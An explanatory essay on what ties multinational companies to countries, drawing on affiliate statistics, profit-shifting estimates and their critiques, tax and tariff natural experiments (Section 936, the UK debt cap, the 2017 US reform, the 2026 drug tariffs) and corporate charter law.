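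UNCTAD connects the expansion of East Asian suppliers to their wish to keep market access and make their supply chains more resilient. If that is right, the American and East Asian figures both fit the large-market claim, because American companies are investing more in their large home market and Asian companies are going abroad to be near their customers. However, a company can also raise its foreign share by selling a domestic business, so a rise as steep as Sony's does not necessarily mean that it moved factories.

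### Selling abroad with few foreign assets

Companies that sell online can have many foreign customers and very little foreign property. Suppose a software company makes 60% of its sales abroad but has only 20% of its assets and 25% of its employees there. UNCTAD's transnationality index averages these three shares, so the company scores 35, which suggests it is mainly domestic even though most of its sales are foreign. For companies like this, it is better to look at the three shares separately.

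Such a company is tied to foreign markets differently from a carmaker with plants there. If a foreign government bans its product, the company loses revenue but no factory, and it can keep its engineers and most of its equipment working for other markets. The government can threaten to withhold market access, but there are few buildings or machines it could seize. Leaving a small market may also cost the company less than it would cost a carmaker, though a market that provides a fifth of its revenue could still be very hard to leave.

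UNCTAD's top 100 combines mining companies and carmakers with 16 technology and digital companies, so its totals do not isolate this pattern. Across the whole list, the foreign share of sales is only five percentage points higher than the foreign share of assets. Technology companies also do not always keep their foreign assets low. In 2025 the foreign assets of the technology multinationals in the ranking grew by more than 20% on average. Nvidia more than doubled its foreign assets, partly by investing in AI infrastructure abroad, while Apple cut its own by more than 10%.

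Over a longer period, the foreign share of assets at the 14 American technology companies that UNCTAD followed fell by 1.5 percentage points, so they were adding property faster at home than abroad. Data centres were also the main reason that the value of new foreign investment projects rose in 2025. Once an online company builds data centres abroad, it has property in the host countries that it would lose or have to sell if it left.

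## Official statistics on where profits, workers and equipment are

Companies decide how to group countries into regions in their annual reports and seldom give figures for single countries, but statistics offices can require a separate return for each affiliate. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has surveyed American multinationals in this way every year since 1982, and most rich countries have published similar figures since about 2010.

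### American and European multinationals

The table gives 2023 figures for U.S. multinationals from BEA's *Activities of U.S. Multinational Enterprises, 2023* (2025) and its companion article, *Activities of U.S. Multinational Enterprises in 2023*. Value added is roughly a firm's sales minus its purchases from other firms, and capital spending covers land, buildings and equipment.

| | US parents | Foreign affiliates | Parents' share |
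|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 29.9 million | 14.0 million | 68.1% |
| Value added | $5.3 trillion | $1.6 trillion | 76% |
| Capital spending | $886.1 billion | $216.2 billion | 80% |
| Research and development | $476.6 billion | $81.7 billion | 85% |

These figures include only affiliates in which the parent owns a majority stake. Those affiliates had 90% of all foreign affiliates' jobs and assets in 2022, according to BEA's *Changes in Host Country Employment for U.S. Multinational Enterprises, 2009–2022*.

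Laura Tyson, arguing against Robert Reich, cited figures showing that in 1988 American parent companies employed 74% of their groups' workers, and foreign affiliates did 8.6% of the research. Foreign affiliates now do 15% of it. The two sets of figures may not cover quite the same affiliates, but they suggest only a slow shift abroad over 35 years.

Research is more concentrated at home than employment is, as the home-country claim would predict. But home is also the largest market for many of these firms, so foreign companies that invest in the United States are a better test of whether market size matters. Their majority-owned US affiliates employed 8.57 million people in 2024, or 6.1% of private-sector workers, according to BEA's *Activities of U.S. Affiliates of Foreign Multinational Enterprises, 2024* (2026). American multinationals employ only 14.0 million people in all other countries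 combined. The United States is not these companies' home, so the size of its market more likely explains their presence, although its engineers and suppliers must attract some of them too.

Multinationals do not always employ people where their customers are, however. American multinationals' foreign affiliates have the most employees in India, followed by Mexico, Britain, China and Canada. The largest share of the employees in India work in professional, scientific and technical services, while those in Mexico work mainly in manufacturing. Many of these workers probably serve customers in the United States.

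Eurostat's *Foreign affiliates make 60% of turnover outside EU* (2026), from the EU's statistics office, covers affiliates that parents in EU countries control abroad. It leaves out everything the companies do in their home countries, so its figures make European multinationals look less attached to their home region than they are. In 2024, 49.7% of these affiliates were outside the EU, and they made 60.2% of all the affiliates' turnover. The Brussels Times' headline for the figures, *Over half of EU firms’ revenue and jobs now outside the bloc* (2026), is an overstatement because it ignores the missing home-country activity.

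Suppose a German group has a turnover of 60 in Germany, 16 at its affiliates in other EU countries and 24 at affiliates outside the EU. The affiliates outside the EU make 60% of its foreign affiliates' turnover, but 24% of the group's total. If BEA left out American parents in the same way, all the remaining business would be outside the United States. A fair comparison with the American figures would have to include the controlling companies and their domestic affiliates, on which Eurostat also collects data.

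Eurostat's *Foreign-controlled enterprises statistics* (2024) reports that, among EU groups' foreign affiliates in 2022, those outside the EU had 61.9% of the workers but made only 32.5% of the investment in tangible assets. This could mean that European companies keep their equipment closer to home than their foreign staff. But a single year's figures are weak evidence, because investment varies a lot from year to year and the gap is surprisingly wide. The United States ranked first among host countries outside the EU for turnover, employment and tangible investment, which again fits the claim that multinationals stay tied to large markets.

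### Ireland's output and Ireland's workers

In 2023 American multinationals' foreign affiliates produced the most value added in Britain, Canada and Ireland. Ireland was not among the top five countries for their employment, or among the top three for their capital spending or research.

Value added consists mostly of wages and profit. If an Irish affiliate owns a patent and collects royalties on it, the royalties add to value added in Ireland even if the affiliate hires no one. But some affiliates also have real operations in Ireland. Manufacturing contributed more of the affiliates' value added there than any other sector, and the country has large drug and medical-device plants.

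Figures for all foreign-controlled firms show the same imbalance. In 2023 they produced 71% of business value added in Ireland, 61% in Luxembourg and 50% in Slovakia, according to Eurostat data on EUbusiness. Their share of jobs was highest in Luxembourg, at 45%, followed by Slovakia and Czechia at 28%. Slovakia is not a tax haven, yet foreign firms' share of value added there is far above their share of jobs, probably because foreign-owned car plants use more machinery and produce more per worker than local businesses. Some of the Irish gap must have the same cause.

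In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015. Employment had grown by only a few per cent. The economist Paul Krugman called the result "leprechaun economics". GDP rose so much mainly because a few multinationals had moved very valuable intellectual property to Irish affiliates. The statisticians could not name the companies, but later research pointed to Apple.

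The change affected trade figures as well as royalties. If an Irish affiliate owns a phone's design and pays a Chinese factory to assemble it, the phone can count as an Irish export even though it never passes through Ireland. The Central Statistics Office later introduced modified gross national income, a measure that removes most of these effects. In 2016 it was about 30% smaller than GDP.

### Profit per dollar of wages

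Tørsløv and colleagues turned this kind of imbalance into an estimate of profit shifting. They first calculated how much profit companies report for each dollar they pay in wages:

π = (1 − p) × α / (1 − α)

The capital share, α, is the fraction of a company's value added, net of depreciation, that does not go to workers. The fraction of this capital income that the company pays in net interest is p, and its pre-tax profit per dollar of wages is π. If a firm has value added of 100 after depreciation and pays its workers 75, α is 25%. If it pays no interest, π is 25 divided by 75, or 33%. If it pays 5 in interest, p is 20% and π falls to 20 divided by 75, or 27%.

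National accounts give wages and profits for all companies in a country, and foreign affiliates statistics give them for foreign-controlled companies. Tørsløv and colleagues subtracted the foreign-controlled figures from the totals to get the figures for local firms. In most countries, local firms' profits were 30–40% of their wages. For foreign firms in high-tax countries, the figure was usually 20–30%. For foreign firms in Ireland it was 800% in 2015, and in Puerto Rico 1,625%.

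The method then assumes that, without profit shifting, foreign firms in each haven would earn as much profit per dollar of wages as local firms there. Local firms in Ireland earned $0.68 per dollar of wages, which is higher than is typical elsewhere, while foreign firms there booked $8.00. The method therefore treats $0.68 of that $8.00 as earned in Ireland and the other $7.32 as shifted.

Tørsløv and colleagues did the same for 41 havens and got a total of $616 billion in shifted profit. That is 36% of the $1,703 billion that multinationals earned outside their home countries, but only about 5% of all corporate profits in the world.

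As a check, they made a second estimate from different data: the royalties, service fees and group interest that each haven received from abroad. They counted only the amount above what is normal for an economy of its size, which gave $646 billion. The two totals are close, but the estimates for some individual havens differ substantially. For Luxembourg, the second estimate is nearly twice the first.

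### How far the estimate depends on its assumptions

Foreign firms in havens might be more profitable than local ones for ordinary reasons, such as having more machines per worker. Whether having more machines per worker raises the ratio of profits to wages depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1, adding machines lowers the return on each one just enough to leave the ratio unchanged. If it is above 1, firms with more machines per worker have higher ratios, and if it is below 1, they have lower ones.

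Tørsløv and colleagues assumed an elasticity of 1 and then tried others. At 1.3, local Irish firms with as much equipment per dollar of wages as the foreign firms would have a ratio of 100% instead of 68%, still far below 800%. The worldwide estimate falls to $586 billion at 1.3 and rises to $663 billion at 0.7.

Other assumptions matter more. Large, productive, foreign-owned firms tend to have higher profit-to-wage ratios everywhere, and allowing for this cuts the estimate to $506 billion. Havens also tend to report less profit at American affiliates than US statistics do. Tørsløv and colleagues normally raised the havens' figures to match, and without this adjustment the estimate is $507 billion. The lower bound in the table combines these two changes with an elasticity of 1.3.

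| Billions of dollars, 2015 | Main estimate | Estimate from cross-border payments | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 106 | 89 | 84 |
| Singapore | 70 | 74 | 20 |
| Switzerland | 58 | 50 | 50 |
| Netherlands | 57 | 74 | 6 |
| Luxembourg | 47 | 88 | 26 |
| Puerto Rico | 42 | 44 | 40 |
| All 41 havens | 616 | 646 | 369 |

The estimated share of foreign profits that multinationals shift has a lower bound of 22% and, under the opposite assumptions, an upper bound of 43%. Shifting to Ireland and Puerto Rico is large under any of these assumptions. In the Netherlands, foreign firms are only moderately more profitable than local ones, and most of the estimated shifting there disappears if commercial reasons explain the difference.

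The base year was also the year of Ireland's GDP jump, so the Irish ratio may have been unusually high. But the gap between havens and other countries is much older. In the 1960s and 1970s, American affiliates earned about the same profit per dollar of wages in havens as elsewhere. By 2015, their profits were 346% of wages in havens and 46% elsewhere.

### Objections from Hodge and Forstater

Hodge and the researcher Maya Forstater both criticised a 2018 working paper that put the shifted share at 40%. Hodge calls the method circular. Because it counts only physical capital, any company that earns money from patents will look too profitable for its wage bill, and if those patents are in a low-tax country, the method classes the extra profit as shifted. He compares Facebook, then worth over $500 billion with some 25,000 employees, with General Motors, worth just over $50 billion with about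 180,000. He says this logic would mean Facebook was robbing General Motors of its profits. Patents also lose about 24% of their value a year, against 13% for equipment and software, so their owners need high returns just to replace them.

The published paper partly answers this objection. It measures profits after depreciation and compares American affiliates in the same industries, adjusting for their research spending. Affiliates in havens are still far more profitable, though the comparison covers only seven havens or groups of havens, and its margins of error were wide before 2014. Only 8% of the research staff at American multinationals' foreign affiliates worked in havens in 2014. The patents held there may well be worth what the companies say, but most of the people who could have developed them worked elsewhere.

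This doesn't hold for every haven. In 2023, Switzerland, Britain and India were the top three countries for research spending by the foreign affiliates of American firms. BEA assigns this spending to the country where the affiliate does the research, so at least part of the profit that American firms book in Switzerland probably comes from work done there.

Hodge also thinks the list of havens is too broad, because it puts Ireland, Belgium and the Netherlands, which have ordinary corporate taxes, next to the Cayman Islands, which have none. By his calculation, nearly 78% of the revenue that European countries lost went to other European countries, which he regards as legitimate competition between neighbours. But Belgium accounts for only 2% of the total, so dropping it would hardly change the estimate. In the published version, about half of the profit shifted out of EU countries ends up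 in havens outside the EU, often after passing through one inside it.

Forstater (2018) makes a different objection in *Reading the Missing Profits of Nations*. Profit per dollar of wages varies with the kind of work, so it should vary between countries that do different work. Inditex, the Spanish company behind the Zara shops, employed about 700 designers and 100,000 shop staff. Under normal tax rules, it would report more profit per dollar of wages in Spain, where most of the designers are, than in countries where it mainly has shops. The method does not treat this extra profit as artificial, because Spain is not on the list of havens. But if the company had its buyers in Switzerland, the profit from their work would be counted as artificial.

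She suggests describing the result as profit from intangible assets and finance that companies manage in low-tax countries, without calling it artificial. Other countries also tax some of that profit, for instance by taxing royalties as they leave the country, so governments could recover less revenue than one would expect from the headline figure.

Tørsløv and colleagues accept in the published paper that it is often impossible to say where production "truly" took place. They present their figures as an estimate of how profits would be distributed if companies had no tax reason to shift them. Forstater's wording is more careful, which matters a lot for deciding which government should get the tax. It matters less for understanding what ties a company to a country, because on either description a company can book profit where it has few workers, and that profit is a poor guide to what it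 would lose by leaving.

### What large groups report to tax authorities

A newer source is the country-by-country reports that large multinationals must file with tax authorities, listing their profit, tax, staff and tangible assets in each country. The OECD's *Country-by-country reporting statistics* (2026) combines the reports of over 9,400 groups for the 2023 fiscal year. The low-tax group in these data is the OECD's 29 investment hubs, places whose stock of inward foreign direct investment exceeds 150% of GDP. The list of hubs differs from the list of 41 havens, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

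| Share of multinationals' foreign activity | Profits | Employees | Tangible assets | Tax due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 30% | 36% | 41% | 44% |
| Middle-income countries | 28% | 44% | 30% | 29% |
| Investment hubs | 25% | 6% | 15% | 14% |

(The remainder is in low-income countries, or in reports that do not name a single country.)

Foreign profit per employee is about five times as high in the hubs as in high-income countries. What counts as foreign depends on where a group's ultimate parent is resident, which can be a legal choice. For example, 137 groups with about five million employees in total report from the Cayman Islands.

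The profit figures have a serious flaw, because they can count the same profit twice. Suppose a German affiliate earns 100 and pays it as a dividend to a Dutch holding company in the same group. If the holding company includes the dividend in its own profit, the group reports 200 although it earned only 100, and half of its profit appears to be Dutch. Countries gave companies different instructions on this, or none, and for most reports the OECD does not know whether the profits include dividends from other companies in the group. Double counting is likely to be more common in hubs than in other countries, because holding shares is by far the most common activity of the companies there.

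If only the hubs' figures contained double-counted dividends, these dividends would have to make up about 80% of the profit reported there to bring the hubs' share of profit down to 6%, their share of employees. The dividends would have to make up a little under half of that profit to bring the share down to 15%, the hubs' share of tangible assets. Double counting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between profits and employees, but it might explain much of the gap between profits and equipment.

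The foreign affiliates statistics behind the 36% estimate avoid this problem because they exclude dividends that one affiliate receives from another. Both sources show that low-tax places have a much larger share of profits than of employment, which is reassuring.

The hubs also have 15% of tangible assets, such as equipment and buildings, which is two and a half times their share of employees. This suggests that companies move more than paper profits to low-tax countries. In Tørsløv and colleagues' data, foreign firms in Ireland and Puerto Rico had more tangible capital per dollar of wages than local firms. In Luxembourg, Switzerland and Hong Kong they had less, so companies seem to have put machines in some havens and mostly paper profits in others.

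Some of the 15% may be in the hubs for reasons other than tax, and some may not be physically there. Singapore and the Netherlands have major ports, and companies would build refineries and warehouses near them at any tax rate. The reports also assign assets to the country where their owner is resident for tax, so an aircraft owned by an Irish leasing company counts as an Irish asset even while it flies between cities in Asia. The figures do not show how much of the hubs' equipment falls into either category.

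### Phantom investment

Foreign direct investment is the worst of these statistics for locating real activity, though people use it most often to describe where multinationals are. If a French company owns a German factory through a holding company in Luxembourg, the French figures show an investment in Luxembourg and Luxembourg's figures show one in Germany, so the world total counts the factory twice. Foreign affiliates statistics would count it once, in Germany.

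*What Is Real and What Is Not in the Global FDI Network?* (Damgaard, Elkjaer and Johannesen, 2019) estimates that almost 40% of the world's foreign direct investment, or about $15 trillion, was "phantom investment", which only passes through corporate shells with no real business where they are registered. Luxembourg, with some 600,000 people, had about $4 trillion of foreign direct investment, as much as the United States. The phantom total is approximate because the researchers had to estimate the figures for countries that don't report shells separately.

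They also traced the remaining investment to the countries of its ultimate owners. With both corrections, standard gravity models explained around 25% more of the pattern. Real investment therefore follows market size and distance more closely than the published totals do.

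## What happened when taxes and trade terms changed

Figures on where companies employ people cannot show what would make them leave. To study that, economists look for a rule change that affected some companies but not similar ones, and compare what happened to each group. If employment grew by 3% at the affected companies and by 10% at the others, the estimated effect is a 7-percentage-point reduction in employment growth. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have grown at the same pace without the change. Researchers can check whether the groups grew at the same pace in earlier years, but something else may still have affected only one group when the rules changed.

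### The repeal of Section 936

From 1921 the United States let American companies earn income in Puerto Rico almost free of federal tax, and after 1976 it did so through a tax credit under Section 936 of the tax code. A drug maker could deduct its research costs in the United States and then use the scanner maker's royalty scheme, with no tax on the royalties in Puerto Rico. Congress stopped this scheme in 1982, but the rules on transfer prices stayed lax for a few more years. Companies could also bring profit home from Puerto Rico at once without paying US tax, while other havens only let them postpone the tax until they brought the profit home.

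The Section 936 tax credits cost the US Treasury about $25,000 for each Puerto Rican employee, more than the average employee earned, and over $70,000 for each one at drug companies. Congress repealed them in 1996 and phased them out over ten years.

Suárez Serrato (2018), in *Unintended Consequences of Eliminating Tax Havens*, compared companies that had a Puerto Rican affiliate in 1995 with similar companies that had none. He identified 682 exposed firms, which employed close to 11 million people in the United States. The repeal raised their effective tax rates by 4.65 to 6 percentage points relative to other firms. In the December 2019 revision, exposed firms cut their global investment by 10% and their US employment by 6.7%, and the share of their investment that went abroad rose by 12%. The 2018 version had a larger fall in investment, which Garrett and Suárez Serrato (2019) cite as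 14% in *How Elastic is the Demand for Tax Havens*, along with a 7% fall in employment.

In the 2019 figures, total investment falls to 90% of its former level and the foreign share rises by 12%, which together put foreign investment at about 101% of where it started (0.90 × 1.12). Relative to other firms, the exposed firms invested about as much abroad as before and made nearly all of their cuts in the United States. They only partly resemble the invented firm that gained 9 by shifting profit and 5 by moving. That firm leaves when the haven closes, whereas these firms seem mostly to have shrunk at home without building more elsewhere.

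Most of the exposed firms were manufacturers, and American manufacturing lost many jobs in those years for other reasons. Suárez Serrato therefore also compared counties, adjusting for national trends in each industry. Employment grew 7.2 percentage points less in a county with many exposed establishments (at the 75th percentile) than in one with few (at the 25th), and the gap remained 15 years after the repeal. He estimates that each job cut at an exposed firm led to the loss of almost four more in the area as suppliers and local shops lost business, which is what one would expect when a cluster weakens.

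The repeal would have mattered less if the companies had booked the profit in another haven. Garrett and Suárez Serrato looked for this in the lists of foreign subsidiaries that companies file with the US securities regulator. After the repeal, exposed firms were only 2.8% more likely than similar firms to mention a new haven, which could easily be chance. They were more likely to add Ireland and less likely to add Singapore. Exposed firms' share prices also fell by about 1.4% relative to the market in the days after each of two announcements about the repeal, so investors did not expect them to replace the tax break easily.

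However, a list of subsidiaries does not show how much profit each one books, so a company that already had an Irish affiliate could have sent more profit there without changing the list. Puerto Rico was also an unusual haven because it offered American courts and immediate tax-free access to the money. In the simulation by Ferrari and colleagues, by contrast, much of the profit displaced from Singapore went to other havens. A company that loses an ordinary haven may therefore have less reason to cut investment at home than these firms had.

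### A British limit on deductible interest

In January 2010 Britain introduced a worldwide debt cap, which limited how much interest a large group could deduct from its British profit. A group could deduct interest on net British debt of up to 75% of its gross worldwide debt. The median group over the limit had net British debt equal to 219% of its gross worldwide debt. British debt could exceed worldwide debt because the British total included loans from other companies in the group, while the worldwide total counted only borrowing from outsiders.

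Bilicka, Qi and Xing (2021), in *Real Responses to Anti-Tax Avoidance*, matched 188 groups that exceeded the limit with 188 similar groups that did not, and followed them from 2008 to 2014. In Britain, the affected groups cut their net debt by 64%, their fixed assets by 11.4% and their workforce by 3.9% relative to the others. Across each group as a whole, neither assets nor employment changed significantly, so the companies had moved activity between countries.

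Much of the investment went to countries with higher tax rates than Britain's, because a deduction for interest is worth more where the tax rate is higher. Interest of 100 saves 33 in tax at a rate of 33%, and 28 at the 28% that Britain charged in 2010. Once the cap took away the British deduction, the companies had reason to borrow in places like France and Germany, which made it cheaper to invest there. A country's headline tax rate can therefore be a poor guide to how attractive the country is for a new plant.

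Foreign-owned groups accounted for most of the reduction in Britain. They cut their British workforces by 11.3% and their fixed assets by about a third, while British-owned groups made no significant cuts at home. Both faced the same rule in the same market, so the size of the British market cannot explain the difference. Bilicka and colleagues attribute it to home bias. The British groups held close to 81% of their assets in Britain, and those with the strongest home bias moved least. This is some of the better evidence for the home-country claim, but a group with most of its plants in Britain may stay because moving them is expensive, not because its managers are attached to the country.

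The estimate for foreign-owned groups comes from a small sample, since only 49 of the 197 groups over the limit before matching had their headquarters abroad. The study also has only two years of data from before the rule, during a financial crisis, and Britain was cutting its corporate tax rate over the same period. Bilicka and colleagues found no sign that these events affected the two sets of companies differently. The timing also fits the rule, since the two sets' British assets began to diverge in 2011 and their employment a year later.

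### Telling tax authorities where the staff are

Researchers could also study what happened when the country-by-country reports behind the OECD's figures on profits and employees were introduced. From 2016, groups operating in the EU with revenue above €750 million had to file these reports privately with tax authorities. No tax rate changed, but an official in Germany could now see if a group booked a large profit in Luxembourg and employed almost nobody there.

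A company worried about this could book less profit in Luxembourg or put more people there. *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure* (De Simone and Olbert, 2021) found evidence that many groups added people. It used data on 29,182 groups from 2012 to 2018 to compare affiliates of groups above and below the revenue threshold. It then focused on groups close to the threshold, which should be alike in most other respects.

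The clearest effects were in six countries with favourable tax regimes: Switzerland, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Cyprus and Malta. The affected groups' affiliates there increased their yearly investment in tangible assets by about 2% of total assets, relative to affiliates of smaller groups. Their spending on staff also grew 5.2 percentage points faster. Increases elsewhere in Europe were smaller. De Simone and Olbert detected no change in the groups' total investment, which suggests the low-tax countries gained at the expense of others.

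The investment figure is less certain than the one for staff for two reasons. Companies do not publish capital spending for each affiliate, so the study used changes in the value of each affiliate's tangible assets, but that value also rises when an affiliate receives a machine from another. Several other campaigns against tax avoidance also began at about the same time, some aimed at the very largest groups. The comparison around the threshold helps with the second problem, because a company with revenue of €760 million was probably no more exposed to those campaigns than one with €740 million.

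The result gives some support to Hodge's view that havens compete for real activity. Once officials began comparing profits with staff numbers, companies could use employees in the low-tax country as evidence that the profit belonged there.

### The 2017 US tax reform

In 2017 Congress passed the largest corporate tax cut in American history, lowering the federal rate from 35% to 21% and letting companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. Some companies gained far more than others, depending on what they invested in, which deductions they already used and whether they had taxable profit.

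*Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the tax returns of mid-size and large American corporations to compare firms whose taxes changed by different amounts. Firms with the average tax change raised domestic investment by 20% relative to firms whose taxes did not change. A comparison of listed American companies with similar foreign ones showed an increase of about 15% over the first two years.

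These are differences between firms. The whole economy could not expand in the same proportion, because when all companies invest more, they compete for the same workers and push up wages. Using a model that accounts for this, Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that the reform will raise the stock of domestic corporate capital by 7% in the long run, with an error range of about 2% to 12.5%.

The reform also gave American multinationals a reason to own more equipment abroad. It introduced a minimum tax of 10.5% on lightly taxed foreign income, but exempted income equal to 10% of a company's tangible assets abroad. A company that earns 100 in a country with no corporate tax and has equipment worth 200 there pays nothing on the first 20 of its income and 8.4 on the other 80. If it buys another 100 of equipment and earns the same income, the exemption rises to 30 and the tax falls to 7.35.

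As a result, American multinationals increased their foreign capital by an additional 10–18% in the first two years. Most of the increase was in rich and developing economies with real markets and workforces, and much less was in tax havens. The companies that responded to this incentive also invested more at home. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues conclude that foreign and domestic plants complement each other in production. For example, a new factory in Mexico might need more parts and engineering from Texas. A company that expands abroad is therefore not always loosening its ties to its home country.

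### Tariffs on drugs made in Ireland

A tariff tests the large-market claim more directly than a tax does, because it changes the terms on which a company can reach customers rather than how much of its profit it keeps. American drug makers are a good case, because they make medicines in Ireland, book large profits there and sell much of the output in the United States. Ireland exported more than $100 billion of medicines to the United States in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland and its pharma sector remains in Donald Trump’s spotlight* (2026).

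After more than a year of threats, President Trump imposed a 100% tariff on many patented drugs in a proclamation of 2 April 2026. It took effect on 31 July for a list of named companies and on 29 September for all others, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance and Procedures for Implementing Tariff Adjustments for Specialty Pharmaceuticals* (2026). Few large companies are likely to pay the full rate. Shortly before the first date, Serebrov, in *Rx tariff just around the corner*, expected most or all of the 17 big companies on the list to pay much less or nothing. WilmerHale's *Section 232 Pharmaceutical Tariffs Are Now in Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide for importers, gives the main rates:

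| Patented drugs | Tariff |
|---|---|
| General rate | 100% |
| Made in certain partner countries | 15% in total |
| Made in Britain | No additional tariff |
| Importer has an approved plan to move production to the US | Additional 20% until April 2030, then 100% in total |
| Importer has such a plan and an agreement on US drug prices | No additional tariff until January 2029 |

Drugs made in the United States are exempt, as are several specialised kinds of medicine from some countries. Generic drugs face no tariff for now. *Trump unveils phased tariffs on generic drugs to boost US production* (Miller, 2026) describes a plan to keep their rate at zero for two years, then raise it to 100% and later 200%.

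These terms may not last. A round of tariffs in July 2026 did not apply to the EU or to drugs (*Ireland has been lucky with Trump tariffs so far*, The Irish Times, 2026), but in late November Trump announced plans for new tariffs on trading partners including the EU. The US government has also called American drug makers' investment in Ireland a strategic risk, according to an editorial in The Irish Times (2026).

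A drug maker can respond to a tariff on paper, as it can to a tax. The tariff is a percentage of the import price, and the group sets that price itself when an Irish affiliate sells to its American sister company. Suppose a drug costs 10 to make and sells for 100 in the United States. The group pays 15% tax on profit in Ireland and 21% in the United States. The table shows what the group keeps if the Irish affiliate charges 80, if it charges 20, and if the group makes the drug in the United States at the same cost.

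| What the company keeps | No tariff | 15% tariff | 100% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make in Ireland, import price of 80 | 75.3 | 65.8 | −0.5 |
| Make in Ireland, import price of 20 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 55.9 |
| Make in the United States | 71.1 | 71.1 | 71.1 |

With no tariff, the company does best by charging a high price and booking most of the profit in Ireland. At a 15% tariff, lowering the price gains the company 3.5 and moves 60 of profit out of Ireland without moving any production. An American plant would add only another 1.8 a year, which may not cover the cost of building it. At a 100% tariff, the plant gains the company 15.2. In practice, customs and tax officials limit how far the company can lower the price, but a moderate tariff could still lead drug makers to book profit elsewhere well before it leads them to move production.

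Announcements of new American plants are hard to interpret. Under the tariff rules, a company gets a lower rate once the government approves its plan, so it has good reason to include plants it would have built anyway. Construction permits, and spending on buildings and equipment in company accounts, would be much better evidence. It is too early to know how much of the promised production will move, because drug plants take years to build and pass inspection, and the general tariff has been in force only since the end of September.

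Companies that sign pricing agreements are already making concessions to keep their American customers, which supports the claim that companies stay tied to large markets. For American drug makers, the largest market is also their home country, so their concessions don't show which of the two they are tied to. Foreign companies, which also face the tariff, would be the better test.

### New projects and existing sites

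Real activity responds to tax, but less than booked profit does. Suárez Serrato's estimates imply that companies cut investment by about 1.8% for each percentage point added to their effective tax rate. Ferrari and colleagues estimated that a haven loses about 7% of the profit shifted to it when it raises its rate by one percentage point. The two figures measure different things, so the ratio between them is only rough. The British debt cap allows a comparison within the same companies, which cut their debt in Britain more than five times as sharply as their fixed assets there and about 16 times as sharply as their workforce.

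Most of the real response appears to come from new investment, partly because companies replace equipment gradually. If a company replaces a tenth of its equipment each year and cuts its investment by 10%, it has only 1% less equipment after the first year, so it can shrink in a country for a long time without closing anything.

The companies' behaviour in these studies is broadly consistent with this. Many firms kept operating in Puerto Rico after the tax credit ended. In Britain, the affected groups did not reduce the share of their majority-owned affiliates that were British, although some of those affiliates shrank. British-owned groups responded almost entirely by expanding abroad and made no significant cuts at home. But none of the studies tracks individual plants, so an 11% fall in a group's British workforce could combine many small reductions with a few closures.

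A government that raises taxes or imposes a tariff may therefore see little effect on a multinational for several years, but the change may still determine whether the company builds its next factory there. A drug maker with a working plant in Cork, for example, could keep it open to supply Europe and Asia and build its next one in North Carolina.

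## Legal records on incorporation, contracts and the protection of property

Wherever the drug maker builds its next plant, it will depend on local law as well as on its customers. If a competitor copies its medicine, a wholesaler refuses to pay or someone occupies the plant, it needs a court to act. According to the legal-order claim, any state's courts and property law would be enough. How far this is true depends on which legal service a company needs.

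| Legal service | What it does | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Creates the company and sets the rules between its directors and shareholders | Almost any place that registers companies |
| Contract law | Determines what each side owes the other | Usually any law that both sides name |
| Court or tribunal | Decides a dispute | Any that both sides name, but collecting the money takes a court where the loser has property |
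| Protection of property | Stops others from taking a factory or copying a patented product | The state where the factory stands, or where the patent applies |

### Charters

A charter is the registration that makes a business a legal person, able to own property and make contracts in its own name. It is cheap and rarely requires staff in the place of registration, which is why some writers have proposed legal shells run by software. The law of that place governs relations between directors and shareholders, but not much else. A Cayman Islands company with a factory in Ohio must still follow American rules on wages and pollution.

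Most large groups nevertheless have their parent in a large economy. The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2026) lists 2,098 parents resident in the United States, 937 in Japan and 836 in China, based on country-by-country reports for 2023. The Cayman Islands had 137 and Bermuda 70, together about 2% of the total. The Bermuda groups together employ more than 900,000 people, about 14 times the island's population.

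These counts follow tax residence, so a Cayman company run from London can appear in the British figure. They also omit some offshore jurisdictions, including the British Virgin Islands, because only 60 of the 109 jurisdictions that require such reports supplied figures. Offshore charters are therefore more common than they appear in the table of parents. The American figure is a better guide to incorporation, because tax residence there depends only on the charter.

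American companies can also incorporate in any of the 50 states, and most large ones choose Delaware, which has about a million inhabitants and a specialist business court. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* reports that over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there. The state collected about $2.05 billion from company taxes and fees in the 2025 fiscal year, so it would lose a lot of revenue if they left.

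Some companies moved their incorporation out of Delaware after January 2024, when a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, worth about $56 billion. Musk moved SpaceX's and Tesla's incorporation to Texas that year. Dropbox and Roblox chose Nevada in 2025, and Coinbase announced a move to Texas. Their boards wanted rules that made it harder for shareholders to sue, or courts they thought more predictable.

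In March 2025, Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21, which gives deals between a company and its controlling shareholder a "safe harbor" from many lawsuits if independent directors or the other shareholders approve them in the prescribed way. The law also limits which internal records shareholders can demand. Delaware's secretary of state told a state panel that it had helped calm companies' anxiety, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026).

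Delaware's figures only partly support this. The state registered 334,461 new entities in 2025, over 15% more than in 2024. But 70% of them were limited liability companies, many of them small, and the departure of a few dozen large corporations would not show in such a total. Delaware's share of the Fortune 500 has hardly moved, and the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2024 Annual Report* put it at 66.7%. New listings may be a more sensitive measure. Delaware companies made up nearly 70% of American stock-market debuts in 2025, down from about 80% in the years just before.

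Managers gained from this competition at some cost to shareholders. But Tesla's move to Texas did not relocate its California factory or take the company outside federal tax, securities and patent law. Moving a company's legal home abroad is harder than moving it to another state. If an American company puts itself under a new foreign parent, US tax law still treats that parent as American when the company's old shareholders keep at least 80% of it, unless the group has substantial business in the new country.

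### The law of a contract

Companies can choose contract law from a place other than the one that chartered them. Eisenberg and Miller (2009), in *The Flight to New York*, studied 2,882 important contracts that American companies had attached to securities filings in 2002. Of these, 46% named New York law and 15% named Delaware law. Outside mergers and a type of business trust, companies rarely chose Delaware law, even though many had Delaware charters. New York's lead was greatest in financing contracts.

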